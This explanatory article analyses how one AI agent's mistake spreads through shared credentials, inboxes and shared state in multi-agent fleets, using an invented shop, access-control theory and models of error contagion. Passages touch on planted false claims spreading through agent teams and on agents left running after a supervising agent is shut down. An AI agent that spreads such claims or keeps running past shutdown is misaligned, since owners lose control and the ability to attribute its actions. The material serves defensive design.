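# How One AI Agent's Mistake Spreads Through Shared Credentials, Repositories and Inboxes

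## Agents that share accounts, repositories and inboxes

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with tools, such as sending email, running code or calling an online service, over many steps. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, a surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it. A wrong figure in a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person uses it, but an agent might use its own wrong figure to make a payment a few steps later.

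Claude Tag, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, works inside the workplace chat program Slack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), a user tags the agent with a request in plain words, and the agent breaks the request into stages, works through them with its tools, and can schedule further work for itself over hours or days.

A fleet is a group of agents, typically between two and a few dozen, that one person or organisation runs. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog defines an "AI organization" more strictly, as a system whose agents have different roles, communicate with one another and work toward a common goal. A fleet doesn't have to meet any of these conditions, and two of its agents that have never exchanged a message can still wreck each other's work if both log in with the same password.

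### Credentials and scopes

To act on anything outside its own program, an agent needs a credential, which is whatever a service accepts as proof of the right to act. The simplest is an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. With an OAuth access token, a person signs in and approves a list of permissions, and the service issues a token that lets a program act in that person's name without having the password. A service account is created for a program and has its own name in the logs. A web browser keeps a login session after someone signs in, and an agent that operates the browser can do whatever that person could. Anyone who holds one of these credentials can use it in most cases. If two agents send the same API key, the service can't tell them apart.

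A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, and two credentials for the same service can differ a lot in scope. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives the example of an agent that has read-only access to a data warehouse (a company's central store of records) in a general channel but can also write to it in the data team's private channel. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Tag starts with no access of its own to outside systems. An administrator then connects services and grants access to repositories, which hold a project's code and its history. Anthropic's support pages say that the administrator sets credentials and repository access at three levels, each of which inherits from the one above. Inheritance saves work, but it also means that a generous grant at the top applies to every channel below it until somebody overrides it.

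### Why small teams share

Several agents can end up sharing one credential even when their owner is careful. Many services charge per seat, so giving four agents their own accounts costs four times as much as having them share one. An owner can paste one token into four configuration files in a few minutes, but working out the minimum permissions for each agent takes an afternoon and has to be redone whenever an agent's job changes. Many services also offer accounts only for people, and require a name and phone number, so the agent uses a person's account.

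Borrowing a user's permissions works tolerably for an assistant with one user. Anthropic says it fails for an agent that a team shares, because the agent keeps acting long after the person who asked has logged off, and because no single person's permissions are right when three engineers and a product manager are all steering it. Anthropic therefore gives the agent its own accounts, so that it posts in Slack as the Claude app and queries the data warehouse under a service account. The company acknowledges that, as a result, a channel member who cannot open a repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings give Claude access. Some sharing remains, because all the public channels in a workspace use the same identity, although each private channel gets its own.

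There is also a reasonable argument for wide access. Anthropic reports from its own use that each connected system makes the others more useful, and that the teams who get the most from Claude grant generous access at the start and reduce it later. Anthropic sells Claude, so its report deserves somewhat less weight, but the argument is sound up to a point. An agent needs to see an order to check a refund against it, for example. The argument supports wide permission to read data better than wide permission to change it, but a single administrator token usually grants both.

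### One fleet and one wrong number

Suppose a small online shop runs four agents. Triage reads the support inbox and records what each customer wants. Coder writes to the repository that holds the website's code. Billing issues refunds, and Reporter sends the owner a weekly summary. All four share one mailbox, one repository and one administrator token. The token lets them do anything the owner could do in the shop's systems, including editing orders, moving money, changing prices and creating more tokens.

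The shop is invented, but real agents divide work in this way. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes Claude agents that maintain a codebase together. They triage feedback, plan, write code, review changes and report status, each on its own schedule, while people set the goals and review the output. Unlike the shop's agents, they have their own credentials. The AI Village, a public experiment that began with four agents, is close to the shop in size. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* lists a group chat, email and Google Docs among the ways its agents communicate.

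On Monday a customer emails the shop to ask for a refund of $105, written as "105.0". Triage loses the decimal point, so the amount in the record is $1,050.

Triage then compares its record with the order, finds a total of $105, and concludes that the order contains a typing error. It changes the order to $1,050. This is spread through access, in which an agent's mistake does harm beyond its own task because its credential gives it access to other agents' resources. Triage's job is to read mail, so it never needed permission to edit orders. No other agent has read anything or done anything wrong at this point. If Triage's credential had only allowed it to read orders, it would have got an error message and the order would still be correct.

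Triage also leaves a note in the shared mailbox that a refund of $1,050 is due. Billing reads the note and pays, and on Friday Reporter adds the figure from the same note to the weekly summary. Here the mistake spreads through messages, which happens when an agent writes its error to an inbox, channel, file or memory and another agent acts on it. A narrower scope for Billing would not have helped much, since Billing has to be able to issue refunds. Checking the note before paying might have helped, but not if Billing compared it only with the order. Triage had altered the order an hour earlier, so the two records agree, but both come from the same misreading, which only the customer's original email would expose.

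Anthropic's article on human-agent teams recommends writing more down in shared places, because agents build their understanding entirely from the text that a team makes searchable. This gives agents more context, but they can find a false line as easily as a true one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. A shared mailbox makes them peers, and Billing can't tell from Triage's note whether the figure is an instruction, a guess or a copy of what the customer wrote.

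The third route is shared state, in which one agent changes or exhausts something that others depend on, such as a quota, a login or a branch (a line of work within a repository). A mistake can spread this way without a misused permission or another agent reading it. Suppose the payment service lets the shop refund $1,500 a day. The mistaken refund leaves $450 of that, when the correct amount would have left $1,395. That afternoon, Billing correctly submits a $600 refund for another customer, and the payment fails. The second customer's case contains no error, so the cause is hard to find for anyone who starts from the failed refund.

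In code, a collision is usually a mismatch between two changes. *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026) describes one developer changing an API, the agreed form in which programs call one another, while another writes code that calls the old version. Each change looks fine alone, and the collision may not show until someone combines them. Hall notes that this problem is older than Git, the version-control program most developers use, and did not begin with coding agents.

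The same is true of the other two routes, since office workers also share passwords and believe each other's memos. Agents mostly change the pace of the work and the number of workers doing it. Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, that the company's count of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that someone has accepted) had risen tenfold in a few months while headcount grew by about 40%. Wang has a product to sell, and a count of merged changes is a crude measure of output, but it is a fairly direct measure of how often agents' work is combined in one repository.

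It helps to distinguish the routes because fixing one can leave the others open. If the owner narrows the permissions on Triage's token, the edit to the order fails but the note still goes out. If the owner gives every agent a separate copy of the repository, the agents still share the daily refund limit.

### Blast radius and cascade

The blast radius of a mistake is everything that it can damage before someone or something stops it, so it depends on both reach and time. Triage's reach covers whatever the administrator token permits, plus whatever the other agents will do based on Triage's notes. It can be wider than the token's listed permissions, because the holder of one credential can often use it to obtain another. Time matters because the damage grows. If the owner spots the wrong record before Billing's next run, there is only one line to correct. By Friday, the damage is an overpayment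 of $945, a false order, a customer still waiting for $600 and a summary with a wrong total.

Sharing access lets a mistake continue for longer as well as spread further. When an agent has its own identity, an administrator can revoke it and end that agent's access everywhere, a benefit Anthropic claims for Claude Tag. The shop's owner can only revoke the one token, which halts all four agents. The logs don't help the owner much in deciding whether to do so, because every refund, edit and price change appears under the same administrator's name. An owner who is unsure which agent went wrong, and would have to stop the whole business to find out, will probably wait a while before revoking the token.

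A cascade is a failure in which one agent's error causes errors in others, which cause more in turn. The overpayment hardly counts as one, because Billing repeated Triage's error and the chain ended there. But suppose Reporter writes in its summary that refunds on one product have jumped. Coder reads the summary, takes the jump as a sign of a pricing bug, and changes code that was correct. New orders then have the wrong prices. Customers complain to the support inbox, where Triage reads the complaints and records more refunds. Each step is a sensible response to the one before it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems* post warns more generally that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into outcomes nobody wanted.

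### Mistakes and attacks

The $1,050 figure was a mistake, whereas an attacker deliberately chooses false or harmful content so that an agent will act on it. Once the figure is in Triage's record, a mistake and an attack proceed the same way, with the same note, token and payment. Demonstrated attacks are therefore good evidence of how far a mistake can spread through a shared credential or channel.

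They are poor evidence of how often honest errors do harm, or how much. An attacker looks for the most harmful action available and tries again after a failure, while the harm from a lost decimal point depends on chance. Some defences also work on only one of the two. A filter that looks for hostile instructions will pass Triage's note, which is polite, plausible and comes from a colleague. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic counts confabulation, or confidently stating things that are false, among their current weaknesses.

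### Shared workspaces in 2026

Products that put several agents, or one agent and many people, into a common workspace became ordinary in 2026. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) names five products and features that bring agents into contact. Claude Tag, launched in June, puts a single Claude in each Slack channel to serve everyone there. Cross-session messaging lets separate sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write to each other. The DoorDash CLI, a command-line tool for ordering food, lets several people's agents add to one group cart. Slack Code, announced in August, brings Claude Code, Devin, GitHub Copilot and an agent from the web company Vercel into channels that a whole team can watch and steer. The most recent are OpenAI's dots, launched on September 29 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). *Vibe Check* (Shipper,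 2026) describes dots as persistent agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time. It also describes Space, a place for files much like Google Drive. OpenAI had already introduced workspace agents, which a team builds once and uses together (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*).

Unlike the shop's four agents, the agents in several of these products each work for a different person. Paliskara and colleagues found that groups fared worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody.

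A launch shows what companies can buy, but it is much less clear how many have bought it or how they set up the accounts. Anthropic said in June that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code, but few firms will resemble Anthropic. Paliskara and colleagues also cite a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code would write 20% or more of daily commits (saved changes to code) by the end of 2026. That projection covers one agent's output, not how many of those agents work under a shared login.

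## How far a shared credential reaches: access theory

Triage could change the order because its token allowed it, although reading mail never requires that permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out a rule against such grants for computers that many people used at once. The first part of the article, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, two of which apply directly to a fleet.

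Least privilege is the rule that each program and user gets only the access the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave its main purpose as limiting the damage from accidents and errors, though people now mostly cite it as a defence against intruders. Their example is a user responsible for very valuable information who logs in under a second identity, without access to that information, whenever the work doesn't involve it. The user is fully authorised and does this only to guard against their own mistakes.

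Least common mechanism is the rule that users should share as few mechanisms as possible, especially ones they all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend giving each user a library copy of a procedure rather than having everyone share one, because a user can then avoid a faulty copy. The shop's shared token, mailbox and daily refund limit all break this rule.

The two authors presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look harder at a design. They also explained why excess access tends to last. An owner who gives Billing too few permissions finds out the day its first refund fails, but if Triage has too many, everything works normally until Triage makes a mistake such as dropping a decimal point.

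### The confused deputy

Narrow permissions do not prevent every accident of this kind. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory as the statistics. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler wrote debugging output over it, destroying the billing information.

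No step broke the system's rules. Hardy considered making the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because some users might have a legitimate reason to write to that directory, and someone would have to keep updating the list of sensitive files. Limiting the compiler's own permission to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. A program that misuses its own authority on another's behalf in this way is called a confused deputy.

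An agent with its own accounts is in this position most of the time. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the question of whether the agent holds a valid credential from the question of whether someone entitled to this particular action delegated it. Most services check only the credential. The model is unlikely to make up for that, because training does not generally teach models to question the authority of whoever prompts them (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

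Billing can be a confused deputy even if the owner narrows every token. Triage has no permission to issue refunds, but it leaves its note, and Billing pays $1,050 under its own proper permission. The note plays the same role as the file name that Tymshare's user typed.

### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. On Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without stating which permission it is relying on, and the system checks what the user's account may do.

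Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrate the risk of excess permissions with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names, and because the user might type any name, it needs access to every file the user can open. The command "cat", as they use it, receives two files that another program has already opened, so it needs no other access. Unix runs both with all the user's permissions. If Unix gave each command only the access it needs, a bug in "cat" could damage only one file, while a bug in "cp" could still damage any file the user can open.

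An administrator token makes all of the shop's permissions ambient, because the program around Triage attaches the token to every request. A request to change an order doesn't show that the sender was supposed to be reading mail. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, since an agent that logs in to a tool server can use every tool there without another check.

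Agents use permissions they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a weaker one would have worked. The figure covers only tool choices, so it doesn't show how often those choices caused harm.

Giving an agent several narrow credentials helps only if it picks the one that fits the purpose. Miller and colleagues warn that somebody who tries every key on the ring until the door opens risks becoming a confused deputy again. An agent does the same when it receives an error message and then tries the next token in its configuration file.

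### Calculating reach

A credential's listed permissions are only the start of what its holder can do. To determine whether a user, O'Hara, could in any way get access to file X, Saltzer and Schroeder say one must check whether O'Hara has access now, can change the file's access rules, can change who may change those rules, and so on. In the second part of their article, *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, they apply the same procedure to catalogs, which hold a user's access rights. What a user can open includes everything the user's catalog leads to, directly or through other items.

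An agent's reach is all the permissions of its credentials, plus those of any credential it can read or create, repeated until nothing new is added. In symbols:

- R₀ is the set of permissions on the credentials the agent holds.
- Rₖ₊₁ is Rₖ plus the permissions of every credential that Rₖ allows the agent to read or create.
- The agent's reach is Rₖ at the first step where Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ.

The calculation always ends, because a system has a finite number of permissions and each round either adds at least one or is the last.

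Suppose the shop's work involves 12 distinct permissions and each of its four agents needs three, with no overlap. Triage looks up orders, writes customer records and replies to customers. Coder reads the repository, writes to it and publishes the website. Billing edits orders, issues refunds and records payments. Reporter reads sales totals, reads web traffic and emails the owner. These 12 exclude the shared mailbox, which all four agents use, and the administrator token's power to create more tokens.

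| Arrangement | Triage | Coder | Billing | Reporter | Agent-permission pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared token | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Four separate tokens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Separate tokens, but Coder can read a file that holds Billing's key | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

With the shared token, 36 of the 48 pairs are not needed for any agent's task. In the last row, the first round of the calculation adds Billing's three permissions to Coder's. The second round adds nothing, so Coder's reach is six permissions. If Billing's key could also create administrator tokens, the second round would give Coder all 12, even though the owner gave Coder access only to a repository.

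The excess grows quickly with the size of the fleet. If n agents each need m permissions that no other agent needs, separate tokens give n × m agent-permission pairs and a shared token gives n² × m. For 24 agents with three permissions each, separate tokens give 72 pairs and a shared token gives 1,728.

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, made this kind of calculation for a real organisation. They studied an attack in which an intruder takes over one computer, uses the logins of whoever is signed in there to take over others, and repeats the process. Over eight and a half days in March 2007 they recorded who logged in where, and combined this with records of who had administrator rights on which machines. The resulting map had about 350,000 machines, accounts and groups, with 4.5 million links between them. An intruder could have reached more than 1,000 other machines from 981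 of the 1,000 they picked at random.

Dunagan and colleagues attribute this to decisions that each made sense locally, such as an administrator giving a large group access to one machine for a presentation and forgetting to withdraw it. Their software proposed 9,000 links or groups of links to cut, and they judged that the organisation could remove 1,745 of them without stopping anyone's work. After those were removed from the map, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines still led to more than 1,000 others. With a simpler method, which ranked each group by its own membership and rights, about half of the sampled machines still did. This suggests that an owner can't find the dangerous grants by looking at each one separately.

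The study is old and concerns people's accounts and deliberate intruders. But it measures how far access to those accounts reaches, not how the intruders behave, so an agent with the same logins would have the same reach.

### Attribution and revocation

The shop's owner could not tell from the logs which agent had acted, or stop one agent without stopping all four. Both problems would remain even if all four agents needed the same permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants access, and they define it as the unit of accountability. A service's log records principals, and the shop's four agents count as one. The owner might match the time of an edit against each agent's transcript, but only if the programs that run the agents keep transcripts. With four separate tokens, the log would show which agent acted. Least privilege also narrows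 the possibilities before anyone checks the log, because only Billing could have edited an order.

Agents can share a permission and still have separate identifiers. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* describes a design in which a running program carries two identifiers, one for its user and one for a group the user belongs to. The system grants access if either identifier is on the access list. Four agents could then use the group's access while the log recorded each agent's own identifier.

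The same text explains why a copied credential is hard to take back. A user, Doe, lets another user, Smith, read a file by giving him a copyable ticket, and then realises that the file contains something confidential. Doe cannot disable Smith's copy and can only destroy the file, which also cuts off everyone Doe still trusts. The shop's owner is in Doe's position with Triage's copy of the token. In 1974, Redell proposed giving each recipient a separate intermediate object that points to the file, so that destroying one object ends only that recipient's access. A separate token for each agent has the same effect.

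Stopping an agent in the middle of its work is awkward even with separate tokens. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that letting a user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may be very disruptive. For chains of agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a revocation interrupt the running agents, because a check at the start of a long task will miss a later revocation. It also warns that when somebody shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it started may keep running.

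### What reach leaves out

Reach is an upper bound on direct damage, not a probability. Miller and Shapiro note that a bound based only on the arrangement of permissions can either rule an action out or leave it possible. Such a bound can show that Triage will never issue a refund directly, but not that it ever would.

Risk depends not only on reach but also on how likely each failure is and how much each permission matters. For stolen or compromised credentials, Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, multiply the probability of losing control of each credential by the total importance of everything it reaches, then add up the results. Suppose each of the shop's agents has a 2% chance per week of an error that damages everything within its reach, and every permission has an importance of 1. Separate tokens give 4 × 0.02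 × 3 = 0.24, and the shared token gives 4 × 0.02 × 12 = 0.96. The shared token's sum is slightly too high because it counts the same damage twice if two agents fail in the same week. If failures are independent, the exact figure is 12 × (1 − 0.98⁴), or about 0.93.

Agents that run on the same model may well misread the same email in the same way, so their failures are probably not independent. Taipale and Lainio's sum is still an upper bound in that case. The weak parts of the estimate are the 2%, which is invented here, and the assumption that an error does as much damage as possible, which honest errors seldom do. Taipale and Lainio also had to invent their risk figures. In a simulation built from records of real service traffic, dividing the services among up to six separate credential systems reduced average expected damage by as much as 36%, within a limit on added delay.

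Reach also doesn't measure amounts. Refunding $105 and refunding $1,050 use the same permission, and Billing needs it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a budget. Each resource has a damage score, each agent in a chain of delegation has a ceiling, and every action counts against that ceiling. The paper proves that an agent's maximum damage can't exceed that of the agent that delegated to it. The proof requires each delegation to narrow the scope, so it wouldn't cover a key that Coder finds in a file, since nobody delegated that access.

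The largest omission is harm done through messages. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguished between acquiring the right to read something and merely getting a copy with other people's help. Miller and Shapiro extend the distinction to actions. They use "permission" for what a program may do directly and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs that respond to it.

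Separate tokens reduce the shop's direct total from 48 pairs to 12. But all four agents read the shared mailbox, so a note from any of them might lead any other to use its permissions. If we know nothing about how the agents respond to notes, the bound on each agent's authority is still 12, and the total is still 48. Miller and Shapiro's method allows a lower figure when we know something about the agents' behaviour. For example, if Billing always checked refunds against the customer's original email, Triage's notes could no longer cause a wrong refund. So the shop's safety depends partly on how readily the agents act on each other's notes without checking them, which a list of permissions doesn't show.

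The calculation also leaves out shared state, such as the daily refund limit. Shared state is covered by a different rule, the principle of least common mechanism. Issuing separate tokens doesn't separate the refund limit, because it applies to the whole shop.

### The case for fewer credentials

The main objection to separate credentials is that somebody has to create, store, renew and eventually cancel each one, and each is another secret that can leak.

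The risk of leaks is a weaker argument for sharing one token than it seems. Suppose each stored copy of a token has the same small probability q of leaking. One shared token with 12 permissions, stored in one place, exposes an average of 12q permissions. Four separate tokens with three permissions each, stored in four places, also expose an average of 12q, because leaks are four times as frequent but a quarter as large. But an owner who shares a token usually pastes it into four configuration files. Each copy can then expose all 12 permissions, so the average is close to 48q.

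An owner can also keep the secrets away from the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks that the agent has a valid grant, and carries out the operation itself. The agent then has no reusable secret to leak. However, an intruder who takes over the intermediary gets every permission it holds, a danger that *AI Identity* raises about tool servers. Keeping the credentials in one well-guarded store is still probably safer than leaving them in four configuration files.

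The objection about management is harder to dismiss. Hardy recalled that he and his colleagues once feared that their design, which gives programs a separate token for each resource, would fill most of the computer's storage. Their systems were usually smaller than conventional ones because the tokens replaced many special-purpose checks. But Hardy worked for a company that sold such a system, and his evidence is about storage rather than administrators' time. Dunagan and colleagues offer better evidence. For an organisation with almost 100,000 accounts, they needed less than three hours to find and review their 1,745 changes, though they had purpose-built software and did not time making the changes.

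Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people will not apply protection correctly unless it is easy to use. A shop owner who tires of working out permissions may give each of the four agents its own token but make every token an administrator, which brings the number of agent-permission pairs back to 48. The separate tokens still help, and they take only a few minutes to create. The owner can now tell the four agents apart in the logs and can stop Triage without stopping Billing, as long as Triage has not created another token in the meantime.

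## Mathematical models of errors passing between agents

Separate tokens limit what each of the shop's agents can do directly, but one agent can still act on another's mistake. The simplest way to estimate how often this happens is to treat the agents as a chain. If five agents work one after another and each gets its step right 95% of the time, all five steps are right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For ten agents, it is about 60%.

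This calculation assumes that no agent repairs an earlier agent's error, and that errors are independent, meaning that one agent's failure does not change the next agent's odds of failing. Errors are not independent in most fleets, because the agents often run on the same model, and even different models go wrong together if they all read the same false record.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this with a single correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and close to 1 for agents that nearly always fail together. In a simple model with this correlation, the agents share one outcome a fraction ρ of the time and fail independently otherwise. With ρ = 0.5, all five agents in the chain are right 86% of the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95⁵).

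That is better than 77%, but the same correlation makes checks much less effective. Suppose one agent checks another's work and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. With ρ = 0.5, both are wrong in 2.6% of cases, about ten times as often.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, prove more generally that shared errors help when any single error spoils the result, and hurt when the result fails only if every agent is wrong. They also measured the effect in tasks where a model had to infer a teammate's hidden habits or goals. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. But three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong 16% of the time, and three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were still all wrong 9% of the time. If the copies' errors had been independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and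 0.15%.

Using a different company's model for the check helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k models. With φ = 0.391, nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes and two are worth 1.4. People often disagree about these questions too, so a second model may help more with a check that has a clearer answer, such as comparing a refund with an email. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more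 correlated among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

### A spread number

The chain calculation covers mistakes that agents make, but not mistakes that they pick up from each other. For those, a rough measure is the average number of further agents that one mistaken agent misleads:

spread number = readers per message × chance that a reader adopts the error × chance that no check catches it first

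With three readers, a 0.6 chance of adoption and a check that catches 20% of errors, the spread number is 3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.44. If the check catches 50%, the spread number falls to 0.9. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for infections. If it is above 1, each case produces more than one new case on average and the outbreak tends to grow, while below 1 the outbreak dies out.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) derives a threshold of this kind for agents, with terms for rejecting a claim, correcting it later and forgetting the correction. It also shows that extra readers raise the number only if each reader gets the full message. If a sender had to divide a fixed amount of communication among its readers, adding readers would not change the number, but a shared mailbox gives every reader the full message.

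The threshold of 1 is exact only for a very large population. At 0.9, one error would eventually mislead 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 agents on average, including the one that made it, which is impossible in the shop because it has only four agents.

The probabilities for a fleet that small can be calculated directly. Suppose Triage posts a wrong note that the other three agents read, and each goes wrong with probability p, which is the chance of adoption times the chance that no check catches the error. In the first case above, p is 0.48, and in the second it is 0.3. Each agent that goes wrong then posts its own message, which gives every agent that is still right another chance to go wrong, again with probability p. The probability that no other agent goes wrong is (1 − p)³. The probability that exactly one does is 3p(1 − p)⁴, because the remaining two must each reject two messages. The other rows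 are calculated in the same way.

| Other agents that adopt the error | Spread number 1.44 | Spread number 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 34.3% |
| One | 10.5% | 21.6% |
| Two | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| All three | 55.6% | 21.9% |
| Average number | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The risk changes gradually as the spread number passes 1. The better check clearly helps, but even with a spread number of 0.9, at least one other agent goes wrong about two times in three, and the whole fleet does more than one time in five. Niu and colleagues found a similarly gradual change in simulations of 32 agents. An error reached at least seven agents in 5% of runs at a spread number of 0.64, and in 20% at 1.2.

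The spread number also doesn't reflect where errors are checked. The table assumes that each reader checks separately. If a single check at the mailbox instead catches half of all errors for everyone, the spread number is still 0.9, but the chance that nobody adopts Triage's first note rises from 34% to 53%, and the chance that all three readers adopt it immediately rises from 2.7% to 10.8%.

Niu and colleagues also tested the arithmetic on six copies of grok-4.3. They gave one copy a false answer, which two, four or five others read. On average, 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 of the readers adopted it, respectively, which is always one third. The test's design fixed this fraction, because each agent saw a stated reliability for its own source and for the incoming report, and adopted the report only when its own source had the lower figure. The test therefore confirms the multiplication but doesn't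 estimate how often agents believe each other in ordinary work. With five readers, the spread number was 1.667, yet the error stopped after the first round because every agent had already read it.

### Following one claim round by round

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having adopted a false claim when the claim becomes a commitment or a working premise in its output. The output may logically imply the claim, or it may depend on the claim without stating it, so that its conclusion or action would no longer hold if the claim were removed. Billing adopts the $1,050 figure by paying it, even if it never writes the figure down. If Reporter wrote that Triage's note gives $1,050 but the customer asked for $105, it would have repeated the figure without adopting it.

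Their model follows one false claim through a fleet in rounds. For each agent i, sᵢ(t) is the probability that it has adopted the claim by round t, and

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

- β is the chance that one message from an agent that has adopted the claim persuades a reader in a given round.
- δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for whatever reason.
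- The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one message succeeds. If β is 0.37 and Billing reads messages from two agents that have both adopted the claim, the chance that Billing adopts it that round is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%. The formula treats the two messages as independent attempts, although Reporter may have copied Triage.

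When few agents have adopted the claim, the model predicts that the number of adopters will grow if β × λ > δ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom. For four agents that all read each other, λ is 3. The rule is unreliable for a one-way chain, where λ is 0 because no message returns to an earlier agent. It predicts no growth there, however persuasive the messages are, but in the fitted model of a five-agent chain the claim still reached 92% of agents, because it can cross a short chain in a few successful handoffs without sustained growth.

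To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents had it in their output over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each of four arrangements of who read whom. The fitted curves missed the observed share of agents by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, but each curve had two adjustable numbers and only about four data points to match. Because a codeword has no meaning, the test measured copying, which their own definition distinguishes from adoption. The fitted β ranged from 0.37 when everyone read everyone to 0.92 in the chain. It shouldn't change so much with the arrangement if it describes only how readily agents accept what they read. On records of real attacks, the model typically missed by about 17 percentage points.

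In a separate test, researchers put a claim with content, an outdated but plausible notice about a data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of six popular agent frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end, even in teams with a reviewer. Agents give their standing instructions more weight than another agent's note, so Triage's $1,050 would probably spread less reliably.

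The mitigation is a program that checks messages between agents and records which claims came from which. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It forwards a claim that follows from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns it to the sender with the evidence. Depending on the setting, it either forwards any other claim with a warning or checks it against outside sources.

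In tests with deliberate attacks, the final result was free of the false claim in 89% of runs with the fastest setting and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) for each usable result, compared with 13,000 for self-review, and took more than twice as long. Holding messages back mattered most. When Xie and colleagues turned this off but kept the checks, only 3% of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no defence.

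The method depends on its confirmed claims being true. If the program confirmed $1,050 from the altered order, every later message that repeated the figure would pass.

### Errors that change form

Agents rarely pass on a claim word for word. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a paper accepted at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, models an error that changes as it moves between agents. The error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation and then of a written narrative, and is finally invisible when a reviewer approves the text. In the paper's example, one agent misstates a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next agent calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and a third writes about supply-chain trouble.

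This chain had four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Each saw only the previous agent's text. The experimenters put 346 wrong numbers into the researcher's output, with dollar amounts off by 15–40%. Without the source documents, GPT-4o spotted 72% of the errors at the first stage and 51% at the last.

They then added a gate at each of the three handoffs, a simple program that compares numbers with reference data. The share of errors that got past each gate was 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The model assumes that what happens at each handoff depends only on the error's current form, so the chance of surviving all three is the product:

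0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

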